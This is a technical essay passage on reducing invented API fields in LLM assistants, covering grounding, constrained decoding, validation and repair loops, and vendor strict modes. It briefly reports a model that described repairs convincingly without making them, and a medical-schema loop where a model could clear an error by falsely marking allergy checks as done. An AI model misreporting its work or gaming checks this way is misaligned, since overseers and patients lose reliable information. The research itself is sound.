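The remaining failures only partly support the objection. With documentation, reasoning and self-review, 195 of the 2,970 programs, or 7%, still did not adopt the change. About 56 of these used the old function, either alone or with the new one. Many others left the change out. GPT-4o mini, for instance, received the documentation for NumPy's new `unique_values` function but called the older `unique`. Another 781 programs adopted the change but failed to run, 48% of them for unrelated reasons such as syntax errors. Much of the shortfall therefore came from weak programming, and models have become much better at programming since these came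 out.

Modified functions were the hardest kind of change. Even with documentation, only 58% of the programs that adopted them ran, possibly because the familiar names prompted the old usage. In the invoicing product, a new date format for `due_date` might therefore cause more trouble than a new field.

Tests suggest that newer models readily follow the text they are given, sometimes when they shouldn't. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models questions about news events along with passages that supported a false answer. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 92.0% of the time on questions about events after its training cutoff, and 42.7% of the time on questions about earlier events, many of which it could answer correctly on its own. The prompt told the model to resolve conflicts in favor of the answer it believed correct, whereas the developer of an embedded assistant would tell it to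 trust the schema. On a subset of the questions about post-cutoff events, telling models to prioritize the passage made them adopt the false answer more often.

News questions differ from API calls, but a similar pattern is plausible in software. A model would then nearly always follow the schema for a field introduced after its training, but less consistently for a field it had learned in an older form. Its behavior probably also depends on how complete the supplied text is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies that seem to contradict each other. In the 2021 study, models kept to their memory 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped names in a passage. In the 2024 study, models followed the context 96% of the time when it was a fluent account. This fits the April study's finding that full documentation works much better than a short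 notice of the change.

### When the search finds nothing

A model that relies on its context will do so even when the context is incomplete. If a search for `tax_region` returns nothing, the field may not exist, but the search may also have used the wrong plan's schema, timed out or covered only part of the documentation. MCP servers can split a long list into pages, so a client that stops after the first page will miss the rest. The *Caching* specification warns that a client may also see gaps if the list changes between page requests.

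Text can be relevant without being sufficient. *Thomson* (2026) describes a part of the FaithEval benchmark that tests for this with 2,400 questions whose accompanying text lacks a necessary detail. One question asks whether solo drivers or carpoolers were the larger group in 2009. The passage gives 2009 figures for solo driving but only 2015 figures for carpooling, so the correct answer is "unknown". An assistant with half of the invoice schema is in a similar position when a user asks about a field from the other half.

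Searches that rank pages by similarity make the problem harder to notice, because they return the closest matches even when none is close. A query for `late_fee_percent` might return a page about due dates. The model could take this as evidence that the field does not exist, or build a plausible answer from the page.

The developer can reduce this risk by having the search tool report what it searched. An exact lookup might report that `late_fee_percent` is not among the five invoice fields for version 4 on the basic plan, and list all five. The assistant can then tell the user that their account doesn't have the field. If the tool reports only that the three most similar pages don't mention the field, the assistant should look up the full schema or abstain from answering. If the search times out, the tool should return an error, never an empty list.

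### When the documentation is wrong

Even a complete search of the documentation will miss features that nobody has documented. `torch.Size` was part of the public interface of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, from its earliest releases, but Cipollone and colleagues found that the official documentation omitted it until July 2024. An assistant with only that documentation could have wrongly told users for years that it didn't exist. To build their benchmark, they therefore also installed each version of each library and used software to list the functions in it, a method called introspection. They counted a function as present only if both sources agreed, and they could not settle 3.4% of the entries. A company can run the same comparison on its own product by generating a schema from the running software and checking the help pages against it.

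Introspection finds the names of an interface's parts but does not reveal everything about how those parts behave. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a support assistant at Amazon that drafted answers from the documentation of a service for running A/B tests. One user reported that a long analysis job had disappeared. A scheduled patch had restarted the computer in the middle of the job, and the restarted job had run into a time limit that the documentation did not mention. The assistant kept to its sources and wrongly suggested that an automated process had replaced the job or that the default view was hiding it.

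Over 43 days the system handled 499 support tickets and found 92 gaps in the documentation, partly by comparing its drafts with engineers' replies. Three language models judged 1,121 claims from the drafts against those replies. The replies addressed only 302 of the claims, confirming 245 and contradicting 57. Most of the errors concerned operational details missing from the documentation. After repairs to the documentation, the assistant answered 35 tickets again, and the judges preferred the new answer 71.4% of the time. Support tickets are probably harder than everyday questions, so the error rate may not apply to everyday use, but the repairs show that a company can use its assistant's failures to improve its documentation.

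Errors that nobody reports are harder to find. If a code change alters how a setting works but the help page isn't updated, the assistant will repeat the old explanation until someone notices. Masoero's system included an agent that watched for such changes. It found no gaps during the trial, but it covered only code with a registered link to a document, so the result is weak evidence of how common these errors are.

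Telling the model to be careful does not solve the problem. Lai and Huang used a prompt that instructed models to check whether a passage was reliable, then answer from it or abstain. On events before its cutoff, GPT-5.1 adopted false answers 74.8% of the time with this prompt, up from 42.7% without it. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained more often.

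Another prompt warned that passages might be misleading and told the models to put their own knowledge first. On the earlier events, it recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced, depending on the model. For a product interface, however, this instruction could lead an assistant to rely on its memory over the version 4 schema and again recommend the outdated field `reminder_days`, so the company has to correct the documentation itself.

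## The case for making invalid calls impossible to generate

Even with the right documentation page in its context, StarCoder2-3B wrote an invalid call 11% of the time. Constrained decoding blocks such calls during generation, so the model cannot write `reminder_days` in a version 4 call, however common it was in the training data.

This method is appealing because ordinary code enforces the guarantee. Putting the schema in the context helps only if the model follows it, and training a model to deny or abstain helps only if it recognizes when to do so. Constrained decoding blocks the same names whether the model is weak or strong, and however the user phrases the request. The developer can test the blocking code like any other software. When the company releases version 5, it compiles the new schema and does not have to retrain anything.

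### How masking works

Before the model starts writing, a program called an engine translates the schema into a form the engine can follow one step at a time. Some engines use a finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. For `update_invoice`, one state might mean "the object is open and already contains `id`". A finite automaton cannot track unlimited nesting, so other engines use a grammar and keep a list of the objects and arrays still open.

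Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the process as a loop:

1. The engine updates its state with the token that the model has just produced.
2. It marks each token in the model's vocabulary with 1 if the token could continue a valid output and 0 if it could not. These marks are the mask.
3. The model calculates a probability for each token as usual.
4. The engine multiplies each probability by its mark, which sets the blocked tokens to zero, and rescales the others so that they add up to 1.
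5. The software picks the next token from the new probabilities, and the loop repeats until the output ends.

The fourth step follows this formula, where *p(t)* is the model's probability for token *t*, *allowed(t)* is its mark, and the sum covers every token *s* in the vocabulary:

```
p'(t) = p(t)·allowed(t) / Σ p(s)·allowed(s)
```

Most field names span several tokens. If the model's vocabulary splits `due_date` into `due` and `_date`, the engine allows `due` at the start of a field name and then `_date`. It blocks `late` as a first token because no field in the schema starts that way. It also blocks the closing brace until the object contains every required field.

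### A request for a late fee

Suppose a user asks the invoicing assistant to add a 2% late fee to invoice 1041. The model starts a call to `update_invoice`, which accepts `id`, `due_date` and `note`, and fills in the `id`. It can now add another field or close the object. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each field name as one token:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after masking |
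|---|---|---|---|
| `late_fee_percent` | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| `due_date` | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Close the object | 0.1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The two allowed options have a combined probability of 0.3, so `due_date` gets 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. Software that always picks the most likely token will choose `due_date`. The schema then requires a date, so the model has to write one even though the user never mentioned any. Without the mask, the model would probably have sent `late_fee_percent`, and the server would have rejected it with an error that the assistant could report. The mask can therefore replace a visible error with a valid change to the wrong field. If the model closes the object instead, the call changes nothing, but the server may still report success.

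Masking also favors `due_date` more than the model's own probabilities justify, because the engine checks only whether a token can lead to a valid call, not how likely the model is to finish one. Suppose that after `due_date` the unconstrained model would write a proper date only 5% of the time and would otherwise write something like "2%". If a developer let it write whole calls freely and discarded the invalid ones, the surviving calls with `due_date` would have a probability of 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01, compared with 0.1 for those that closed the object. Only 9% of the surviving calls would change the due date, compared with 67% under masking. But the developer would have to generate about nine calls for each valid one, and most of the valid calls would do nothing.

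Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how a value can be distorted. A model is about to write "89,000" where the format allows only digits. The engine blocks the comma, leaving the model partway through a number in a form it would not normally write, and it ends up writing "890000".

### When the right element exists

Masking works much better when the product has what the user wants and the model only gets the name wrong. *FARS*, an anonymous conference submission from the early days of tool-using models, relied on this. It let a model guess at API calls while a finite automaton restricted the guesses to a catalog of real ones. When asked to set the volume to 50%, Vicuna-33B without constraints wrote `Volume(action="set volume to 50%")`, although the function's only argument was `level`. With constraints, it wrote `Volume(level=5)`.

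SNIPS is a set of spoken-style requests for things such as music and weather. With no function descriptions in the prompt, the same model chose the right function for 3% of these requests without constraints and 93.6% with them. Adding descriptions and relevant examples raised these figures to 91.4% and 97.3%. So most of the benefit came from telling the model the available names, which either method can do. The constrained model was far worse at filling in functions than at choosing them, and even with descriptions it supplied all the expected arguments for only 59.9% of requests.

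*FANTAstic SEquences and Where to Find Them* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) added a second step for calls that are valid but do not fit the request. Its system, FANTASE, generates several candidate calls under constraints taken from the API documentation, and a small model trained for the purpose then ranks them. The ranking step makes sense because a schema can rule out nonexistent arguments but contains no information about what the user asked for.

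### From API specifications to constraints

These systems handled fairly simple function calls. A web API request is harder to constrain because it combines a method (such as GET to read or POST to create), a URL and arguments in several places. What the API permits in one part also depends on the others. Maninger and colleagues wrote software that automatically translates OpenAPI specifications into constraints written as regular expressions, patterns that text must match.

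The constraints narrow the model's options in stages. Once the model has written the method, it can continue only with URLs that accept that method. The URL limits which arguments it can use, and each argument's name limits the type of its value. The patterns also track which arguments the model has already written, so it cannot repeat one or finish without a required one. The translator processed 34 real specifications, and the researchers checked the resulting patterns against 125 examples of code that the patterns should accept or reject. Small gaps in the patterns matter because models produced output that slipped through them during development. For instance, a pattern must not treat an escaped quotation mark inside a piece of text as the end of that text.

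Maninger and colleagues then compared constraints with retrieval on the WAPIIBench tasks, using the same models with neither as the baseline. For retrieval, the software searched the API's specification and put the five closest endpoint descriptions in the prompt. These included the correct endpoint for 95.2% of tasks.

| Method | Change in correct requests, model finds the endpoint | Change in correct requests, endpoint given | Endpoints not in the specification |
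|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | About +100% | −3% | 82% fewer |
| Constrained decoding | +209% | +143% | None |
| Both | +332% | +111% | None |

Constrained decoding produced no undefined endpoints or arguments with any model. Retrieval left some, and it made no improvement on average when the prompt already contained the endpoint, probably because the retrieved descriptions prompted models to add arguments that the task did not call for. Models often added Asana's `opt_pretty`, an optional debugging argument that every endpoint accepts. Constrained decoding cannot prevent this, since `opt_pretty` is a valid argument.

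When the models had to find the endpoint themselves, combining retrieval with constraints worked best. Retrieval shows the model what each endpoint is for, which a list of permitted URLs indicates only through names. Constraints keep the model from misspelling or inventing an endpoint. The best result with both methods came from the open model DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion parameters), which solved 67% of these tasks. GPT-4o solved 58% with neither method. The researchers could not apply constraints to GPT-4o because they lacked the necessary access to its token probabilities during generation.

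The percentage gains overstate the improvement because the open models started so low. With constraints, they solved an average of 28% of the tasks in which they had to find the endpoint. About 19% of their programs did not run, up from 8% without constraints, possibly because masking pushed the models into text they would not normally write. The remaining programs, roughly half, sent a legal request that did not do what the task asked. With the endpoint given, 57% of programs were correct, 15% did not run, and the remaining 28% were legal but wrong.

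Maninger and colleagues recommend constrained decoding "unconditionally" for writing web API requests, although their own results are a little less favorable. On the 28 tasks from public code, constraints increased correct requests by 69% when models had to find the endpoint, but 6 of the 23 models did worse, and the smallest version of Qwen2.5-Coder lost 82% of its correct answers. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. A current model makes fewer errors without constraints, so they would improve its correctness less, but they would still guarantee that it uses no undefined names.

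### Valid calls with the wrong content

Two 2026 studies of small models, the kind a company might run on a user's device, measured validity and correctness separately. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, including function calls and extracting data from receipts. Between 78.6% and 100% of their outputs fit the schema without constraints, and all of them did with constraints.

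The content usually improved too. Two models had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Constraints fixed this completely, because the prices were correct and only their format was wrong. The content score of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters rose from 0.771 to 0.986 out of 1.

Constraints did not help when a model missed part of the task. One request needed a web search followed by an email, but the smallest model called only the search function, with or without constraints. The schema required at least one call, so the output was valid. The 1-billion-parameter Llama made both calls and received full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

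*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a case in which constraints made a small model much less accurate. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar calls. Every call fit the schema whether the prompt merely asked for the right format or an engine enforced it, but enforcement reduced the share of correct calls from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. In one, the user asked for 30 minutes and the model wrote 180, which a calendar would accept.

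Ray argues that a strict format competes with the task for a small model's limited capacity. But masking alone should not have caused this drop. Every call was already valid without the engine, and if the model's highest-ranked token is valid at every step, blocking other tokens does not change which one ranks highest. The engine probably caused the drop by enforcing something beyond the schema, such as a fixed field order or fixed spacing. That would still be a problem for a developer who uses the engine, but the result may reflect one combination of model and engine more than constrained decoding in general. In a separate test, the accuracy of another small model, SmolLM2, also depended on which of two engines ran it.

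In Ray's main experiment, three small models attempted simple puzzles. Enforcing a schema lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. If answers in an unusable format count as failures, as they would for software that reads the output, the drop was only from 12.0% to 11.0%. The larger change was in valid outputs with wrong answers, which rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A developer who monitored only whether outputs fit the schema would therefore have seen an improvement.

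Constraints do not always reduce accuracy. Geng and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on three reasoning tasks, using a format that left room for reasoning before the answer. With each of the four constraint engines they tried, the model did at least as well as it did without constraints. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%. Ray also got better results by letting small models solve a problem first and then put the answer into the required format. For an embedded assistant, these results suggest letting the model work out which field the user means before it starts a constrained call.

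### Which schemas an engine can enforce

The guarantee also depends on the engine handling the whole schema. JSON Schema has many features, and engines support different subsets of them. An over-constrained engine blocks some valid outputs, which could make a real field or value unavailable to the assistant. An under-constrained engine lets some invalid outputs through. This is more misleading, because the developer may believe that a rule is in force when it is not.

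Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from public code, and tested six engines on them in early 2025. On schemas for function calls, the open engine Guidance produced valid output for 96%, OpenAI's for 89% and Gemini's for 86%. On schemas with 100 to 500 fields, the figures were 41% for Guidance and 9% for OpenAI. OpenAI's engine rejected nearly all the other large schemas at the outset, but every output it produced for the ones it accepted was valid. XGrammar, another open engine, rejected few schemas but let invalid outputs through in 38 of the 45 categories of an official test suite. For a product that needs a reliable guarantee, rejecting a schema is better than accepting it and ignoring some of its rules. Geng and colleagues publish the benchmark through the Guidance project, whose engine did best overall, and all the engines may have changed since the tests.

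Engines also differ in speed, but speed is no longer a strong objection to constrained decoding. The prototype by Maninger and colleagues cut one model's output from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10. Guidance, however, took 6.4 milliseconds per token on the function-call schemas, compared with 15.4 for the model alone, because it fills in text directly when the schema allows only one continuation. If the model has written `"du` in an invoice call, for example, the rest of `due_date` must follow. With XGrammar, Chavan measured a slowdown of less than 4% for most models.

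### Strict modes from Anthropic and OpenAI

A company that uses a hosted model usually cannot install its own engine, so it depends on the vendor's. OpenAI has offered constrained output since GPT-4o. Anthropic introduced it as a public beta in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026, according to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains that adding `strict: true` to a tool's definition guarantees that the tool's name is real and that its arguments follow the schema.

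Both vendors support only part of JSON Schema. The main rules come from Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Fields not in the schema | Schema must forbid them with `additionalProperties: false` | Schema must forbid them with `additionalProperties: false` |
| Optional fields | At most 24 across all strict schemas in a request | None, but a required field may allow `null` |
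| Size | At most 20 strict tools per request, plus limits on complexity | At most 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting per schema |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Not supported | Supported, except in fine-tuned models |
| Output may break the schema if | The model refuses or reaches its token limit, or a listed value differs in capitalization | The model refuses or reaches its token limit |

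Both return an error if a strict schema uses an unsupported feature, so a developer finds out before any user does. Some of Anthropic's software libraries instead remove the unsupported rules from the schema, add them to the field descriptions as text, and check the finished output against the original schema. The model can then still write a number above the maximum, and only the later check will catch it.

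These rules affect how a company should describe its tools. The `update_invoice` schema, with its two optional fields, works unchanged with Anthropic. For OpenAI, the developer has to make `due_date` and `note` required and let both be `null`. A `null` would then mean "leave this field alone", but in many APIs it means "delete the current value". If the application passed the call on unchanged, a request to change the due date could erase the note. The application should remove the `null` fields before sending the call to the invoicing server.

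A product with hundreds of endpoints will exceed Anthropic's limit of 20 strict tools. Anthropic suggests reserving strict mode for tools where a schema violation would cause real problems. In the invoicing product, these would include the tools that send, change or void invoices, while a tool that only searches the help pages may not need it. The application could also load a different set of strict tools for each part of the product.

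Anthropic does not guarantee that a value from a fixed list will be capitalized as it is in the schema, and the output does not indicate when the capitalization differs. The difference usually affects a word after a space, so `draft` and `sent` are probably safe, but a product with a status called "Partly paid" might receive "Partly Paid". If the server is case-sensitive, it will reject a call that the developer believed was guaranteed to be valid.

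### What strict mode leaves open

Even a fully enforced schema leaves many choices to the model. The `id` in `update_invoice` can be any text, including the number of an invoice that does not exist or belongs to another customer. The `note` field can also be any text, so the model could handle the request for a late fee by writing "Late fee: 2%" there. The call would be valid and the note might appear on the invoice, but the product would never charge the fee.

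The model can also answer without calling a tool. If a user asks how to charge a late fee, the assistant can tell them to set `late_fee_percent` to 2, and strict mode for tools will not block the reply, even if no such setting exists. *FARS* also allowed this by design, because its automaton included a separate state for talking to the user, in which the model could write anything. For an assistant that mostly gives advice, constrained decoding of tool calls covers only a small part of what users read.

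A developer can extend the constraints to some of this advice, since both vendors can also enforce a schema on the reply itself. The assistant could return its directions as a list of steps, each with a field that accepts only the labels of menus and buttons this user can open. The application would then turn the steps into text or links. The assistant could not name a button that doesn't exist in that field, but it could still choose the wrong button or describe a nonexistent setting in the explanation beside it. The field also needs a value such as "unsupported" for when no button does what the user wants, or the schema will force the model to pick one.

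## The case for checking every answer against the schema

Validation does not constrain the model as it writes. Software checks the finished output and, if the output fails, returns the error so that the model can try again. In the late fee example, the application would have a record of the error that masking hid.

A validator can also run more kinds of checks than a constrained decoding engine, which has to evaluate every possible next token within milliseconds. The validator runs once on the whole output, and it can query a database, compile code or send a test request to the product. It can enforce rules that depend on the state of the account, such as letting users change only draft invoices. It doesn't need the model's token probabilities, and a developer can apply it to written advice as well as to tool calls.

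### From schema validator to live call

Checks differ in what they catch and how much they risk:

| Check | What it does | Example of an error it catches | Example of an error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validator | Compares a call with the schema | A call that sets `late_fee_percent` | An `id` that belongs to no invoice |
| Type checker or compiler | Compares code with the types that a library declares | A script that reads `invoice.reminder_days` | The same wrong `id` |
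| Dry run | Has the server process a request without saving the result | A wrong `id` or a missing permission | An email that bounces after sending |
| Live call | Runs the request | Anything the server rejects | A valid change that the user didn't want |

A schema validator is fast and has no side effects, so it should run first. It has limits, partly because IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft of the standard, excludes checks against external data sources from its scope. A compiler helps only when the assistant writes code and the library declares its types.

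The product must support dry runs. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* explains how they work on Kubernetes, a system for running software on server clusters. The server fills in default values and validates the request as usual but does not store the result. The invoicing company could build something similar for `update_invoice`. Live calls are safe for reading data, but nobody can take back an invoice that has reached a customer, so the application should use simpler checks first.

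The error also has to reach the model. The Model Context Protocol used to be ambiguous about this, and some client applications handled invalid arguments themselves without forwarding the error. The protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors* changed the rule so that the model receives every such error. Its example is a flight-booking tool that accepts only future dates, a rule that JSON Schema cannot express. When users left out the year, the code editor Cursor typically sent dates in 2024, then repeated the same invalid request three times because the model never received the reason for the failure.

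### A repair loop for the late fee

Suppose again that a user on the basic plan asks for a 2% late fee on invoice 1041. A repair loop might run as follows:

1. The model writes a call to `update_invoice` with `late_fee_percent` set to 2.
2. The validator rejects the call, and the application sends the model this report:

```json
{
  "original_request": "Add a 2% late fee to invoice 1041",
  "error": "unknown field",
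  "location": "update_invoice.late_fee_percent",
  "allowed_fields": ["id", "due_date", "note"],
  "if_no_field_fits": "return unsupported"
}
```

3. The model guesses a shorter name, `late_fee`, and gets a similar report.
4. The model returns `unsupported`.
5. The application looks for a late fee field in the full invoice schema for this account, because `update_invoice` covers only three of the five fields. It finds none.
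6. The assistant tells the user that invoices on their account have no late fee field and that it has not changed invoice 1041.

The lookup in step 5, rather than the failed calls, justifies the denial. If the loop reaches its limit without a valid call, the model may have missed the right field, so the assistant should say only that it could not make the change.

The loop could also end with a bad repair at step 3 if the model put the late fee in `note`, which the validator would accept. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025) describes a safeguard against such repairs. Its repair step gives the model the original requirements and a list of permitted edits, and a repair succeeds only if the result meets all the acceptance criteria for the task. For a late fee, one criterion could be that a dry run shows the correct increase in the amount due.

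### How validation compares with constrained decoding

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, compared repair loops with constrained decoding on the 9,558 schemas in JSONSchemaBench. They counted a schema as covered if the model produced an output that fit it. The loop allowed up to five retries, each with the validation errors from the previous attempt:

| | Vendor's constrained output | First free attempt | Repair loop |
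|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 50.2% in 1.7 seconds | 86% | 94% in 3.6 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% in 1.9 seconds | 91% | 98% in 3.1 seconds |

*Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports overall coverage of 95% for validation with feedback and as low as 50% for popular constrained decoders. The feedback loop typically added 1 to 3 seconds per schema.

Most of the advantage came from the first, unconstrained attempt, before any repair. Constrained decoders support only part of JSON Schema, so they reject many schemas. For example, JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* points out that a rule requiring all items in a list to be unique makes the engine remember every earlier item. A validator only has to compare the items in the finished list.

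The 50% figure overstates the problem for an embedded assistant, whose developer can write tool schemas that the engine supports. On the benchmark's function-call schemas, GPT-5 nano covered 97.0% with constrained output and 98.8% with the repair loop. Decoders also vary, and in *STAGE* (2026) XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 test schemas (94%), although compiling a schema does not guarantee that the engine enforces every rule in it. The case for validation is strongest for complicated schemas. On the hardest group from GitHub, GPT-5 nano covered 9.5% with constrained output and 92.1% with the loop.

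Validation is also an alternative to the first approach, supplying the schema in advance. *Mitigating API Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code via Structured Grounding, Selective Augmentation* (Mali, 2026) tested both on 7,784 tasks covering 1,946 of Amazon's cloud APIs. Without help, 84.8% of the generated code passed a schema check. Repairing the errors raised this to 96.6% with little overhead. Supplying a compact specification every time raised it to 98.4%, but at a much higher cost. The best combination supplied specifications only when a trained model predicted they were needed, then repaired the remaining errors. It reached 98.63% at 1.16 times the original cost. These figures measure whether the code fit the schema, so some of the passing code may still have done the wrong thing.

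### What the error report should contain

The model may not need an error report. When Lee and colleagues discarded each failed output and started again without feedback, coverage was still 94% for GPT-5 nano and 97% for Gemini. Feedback made a clear difference mainly on the hardest schemas, where it added as much as 6 points.

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) got a different result in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*. They renamed fields, left outdated examples in tool descriptions and added similar tools as distractors. On 300 dialogues, Qwen3.5-9B made the correct call 71.7% of the time, and 81.3% after one round of validation and repair. On 200 single requests, repair raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5%. Repeating the same prompt without feedback gained only 1 or 2 points, probably because the researchers set the model's randomness to zero, so a second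 attempt usually gave the same answer.

Repair added about 3.5 seconds per request on average in a timed run of the 200 requests. It helped GPT-4o mini much less, raising its score from 84.0% to 86.0%, because the changes had barely lowered that model's score. Of the 169 wrong calls that Qwen3.5-9B made across both sets after the changes, 33 passed validation, so the repair step did not run on them.

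The most useful part of an error report is probably the list of valid alternatives. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had models plan moves in 50 text adventure games, with up to four attempts at each. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 14 games with only a basic error message. It won 18 when the report also identified the rejected command and its position, and 36 when the report listed valid commands too. Putting the same information in ordinary prose instead of JSON made almost no difference.

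But those games could be won, whereas no valid call can add a late fee, which is why the report above also offers `unsupported`.

An error report can also omit the error that matters. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) ran a validate-and-retry system with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, and 948 of 973 runs succeeded. About a third of the 1,101 error messages reported only that the output was not valid JSON, because the model had wrapped it in code-formatting marks. The content inside the marks also broke a rule, usually a length limit, but the messages did not mention it. Nearly all of these cases came from Claude Haiku 4.5. Verma recommends removing the marks before validation so that the first message reports the underlying problem, but did not test whether this reduces retries.

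Repair loops need a limit. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) allowed up to ten repairs in programming tools built on three inexpensive models. The first three or four repairs produced most of the gains, and there was almost no improvement after five to seven. An invoice call with three possible fields should need fewer repairs.

The validator's result, not the model's account, should determine whether a repair counts as successful. *ReadingMachine* (2026), a system for summarizing large collections of text, asked a model to explain how it had repaired a failing set of themes. The model could explain its repairs convincingly without making the necessary changes.

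### When a check accepts an invented field

An open schema, one without `"additionalProperties": false`, will accept `late_fee_percent`. Pydantic, a popular Python validation library that Verma used, ignores extra fields by default, so the application would receive a valid call with the late fee missing and no error.

Closing a schema with `"additionalProperties": false` can also make it reject valid fields when developers build schemas from shared parts. Suppose the company creates the higher-plan invoice by combining the basic schema with `tax_region`. According to JSON Schema's *object*, `additionalProperties` recognizes only fields declared in the same part of the schema, so the closed basic part would reject `tax_region`. Deleting the line would fix this but open the schema to undeclared fields again.

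A better solution is to leave the shared part open and close the combined schema with `unevaluatedProperties`, which takes fields from both parts into account:

```json
{
  "title": "Invoice, version 4, higher plan",
  "allOf": [{ "$ref": "invoice-shared-fields.json" }],
  "properties": { "tax_region": { "type": "string" } },
  "unevaluatedProperties": false
}
```

The basic plan then needs its own closed schema built from the same shared part. The developer can test both schemas by submitting a made-up field name to each and confirming that the validator rejects it.

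Running software can also accept fields that don't exist. Kubernetes (2023) describes three settings for how its server handles an unknown field. `Strict` returns an error. `Warn`, the default, lets the request succeed but returns a warning. `Ignore` drops the field and reports success. *KEP-2885*, the proposal for this feature, recommended strict checking by default in the official command-line tool. So a request with a misspelled field could fail when a user types the command but succeed when an assistant calls the server directly. An application that passes on only the success code would lose the warning.

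A successful response therefore doesn't prove that a field exists. After setting `late_fee_percent` to 2, the application should fetch the invoice and check that the field has that value. This doesn't work for fields that a server accepts but never returns, such as passwords. For those, the developer can try a nonsense field name in a dry run. If the server accepts that too, its acceptance of the real request doesn't show whether the field exists.

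Validators can also accept invented values, or even encourage them. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, used a repair loop to raise three small models' compliance with a medical schema from 89.0% to 99.0%. The validator checked that diagnostic codes had the right form, but not that they existed. It also accepted the fields for allergy and drug interaction checks only if they were `true`. A model that correctly output `false` would get an error, which it could clear by changing the value to `true` even though the check hadn't been done.

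### Checking code against a record of the API

Developers often ask an assistant for code that uses the product's API, but the answer may be a fragment that doesn't compile on its own. *Hallucination Inspector*, a tool by Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026), checks such fragments without running them. The researchers used the official specification for one version of Android to build a record of every public class, method and constant in it. The tool parses the code, extracts the names and looks them up in this record.

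The schema also records which object each name belongs to. In one example, a model replaced an outdated audio command and wrote `setStreamType` as a method of `AudioAttributes.Builder`. Android has a method with that name, but not on that object, so searching for the name alone would miss the error.

Tileria and colleagues tested the tool on 51 Android updates written by each of two open models, Qwen2.5 and Codestral, and compared it with GPT-5 mini acting as a judge:

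| | Precision, Qwen2.5 | Recall, Qwen2.5 | Precision, Codestral | Recall, Codestral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination Inspector | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that contained an invention, and recall is the share of inventions that the checker found. The tool raised no false alarms, whereas half of GPT-5 mini's warnings about Codestral's code were wrong. The tool missed some inventions, including real method names with the wrong types of argument. The sample was small, and a newer judge might do better, but a lookup takes little computation and gives the same answer every time.

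The tool checks only for invented names, and many of the updates were invalid for other reasons. Qwen2.5 produced 32 invalid updates, including 26 with an invented name. Codestral produced 36, including 21 with an invented name. At the reported recall, the tool would have flagged about 19 of each model's invalid updates and missed about 13 from Qwen2.5 and 17 from Codestral.

### Checking advice in prose

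Chat advice has a looser grammar than code, but the same approach can work. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) cite FActScore, a method that splits free text into claims and checks each one against a source. An embedded assistant could use a narrower version that checks only the interface elements it names.

Suppose the assistant drafts this advice: "Open invoice 1041, set `late_fee_percent` to 2 and click Save." Before the user sees it, the application extracts the invoice field `late_fee_percent` and the Save button, then checks the field against the account's schema and the button against the description of the user's screen. Save exists but the field doesn't, so the application sends the draft back to the assistant with the list of real fields. If the second draft still contains an invented element, the application withholds that instruction and tells the user it could not find a way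 to add the fee.

The extraction step is the weak point. Field names are easy to recognize, but "Send" may be a button or an ordinary verb, and "turn on automatic late fees" implies a setting without naming one. The developer can reduce this problem by having the model return a list of the elements it mentions, each with its type and location. Software should still scan the text for any names the model left off the list.

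The checker also has to distinguish instructions from denials. If it only looked up names, it would reject the true statement "Your invoices have no `late_fee_percent` field" because that field isn't in the schema, and pass the false statement "Your invoices have no `due_date` field" because that field is. When an answer denies that an element exists, the application should block the statement if it finds the element in the schema, and otherwise allow it only if the schema is complete, current and the user's own.

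Looking up names does not catch false descriptions of real elements. If the assistant says that changing `status` to `paid` collects money from the customer, both names will pass the lookup even if the change only updates a label. In DoGBench, inaccuracies like this were far more common than fabrications. To catch them, software would need documentation of what the status does and a reliable way to compare the assistant's description with it, which probably means using another model as a judge. False claims about completed actions are easier to catch. If the assistant says it has sent an invoice, the application can check its log for a successful call to the tool that sends invoices.

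### Correct form, wrong value

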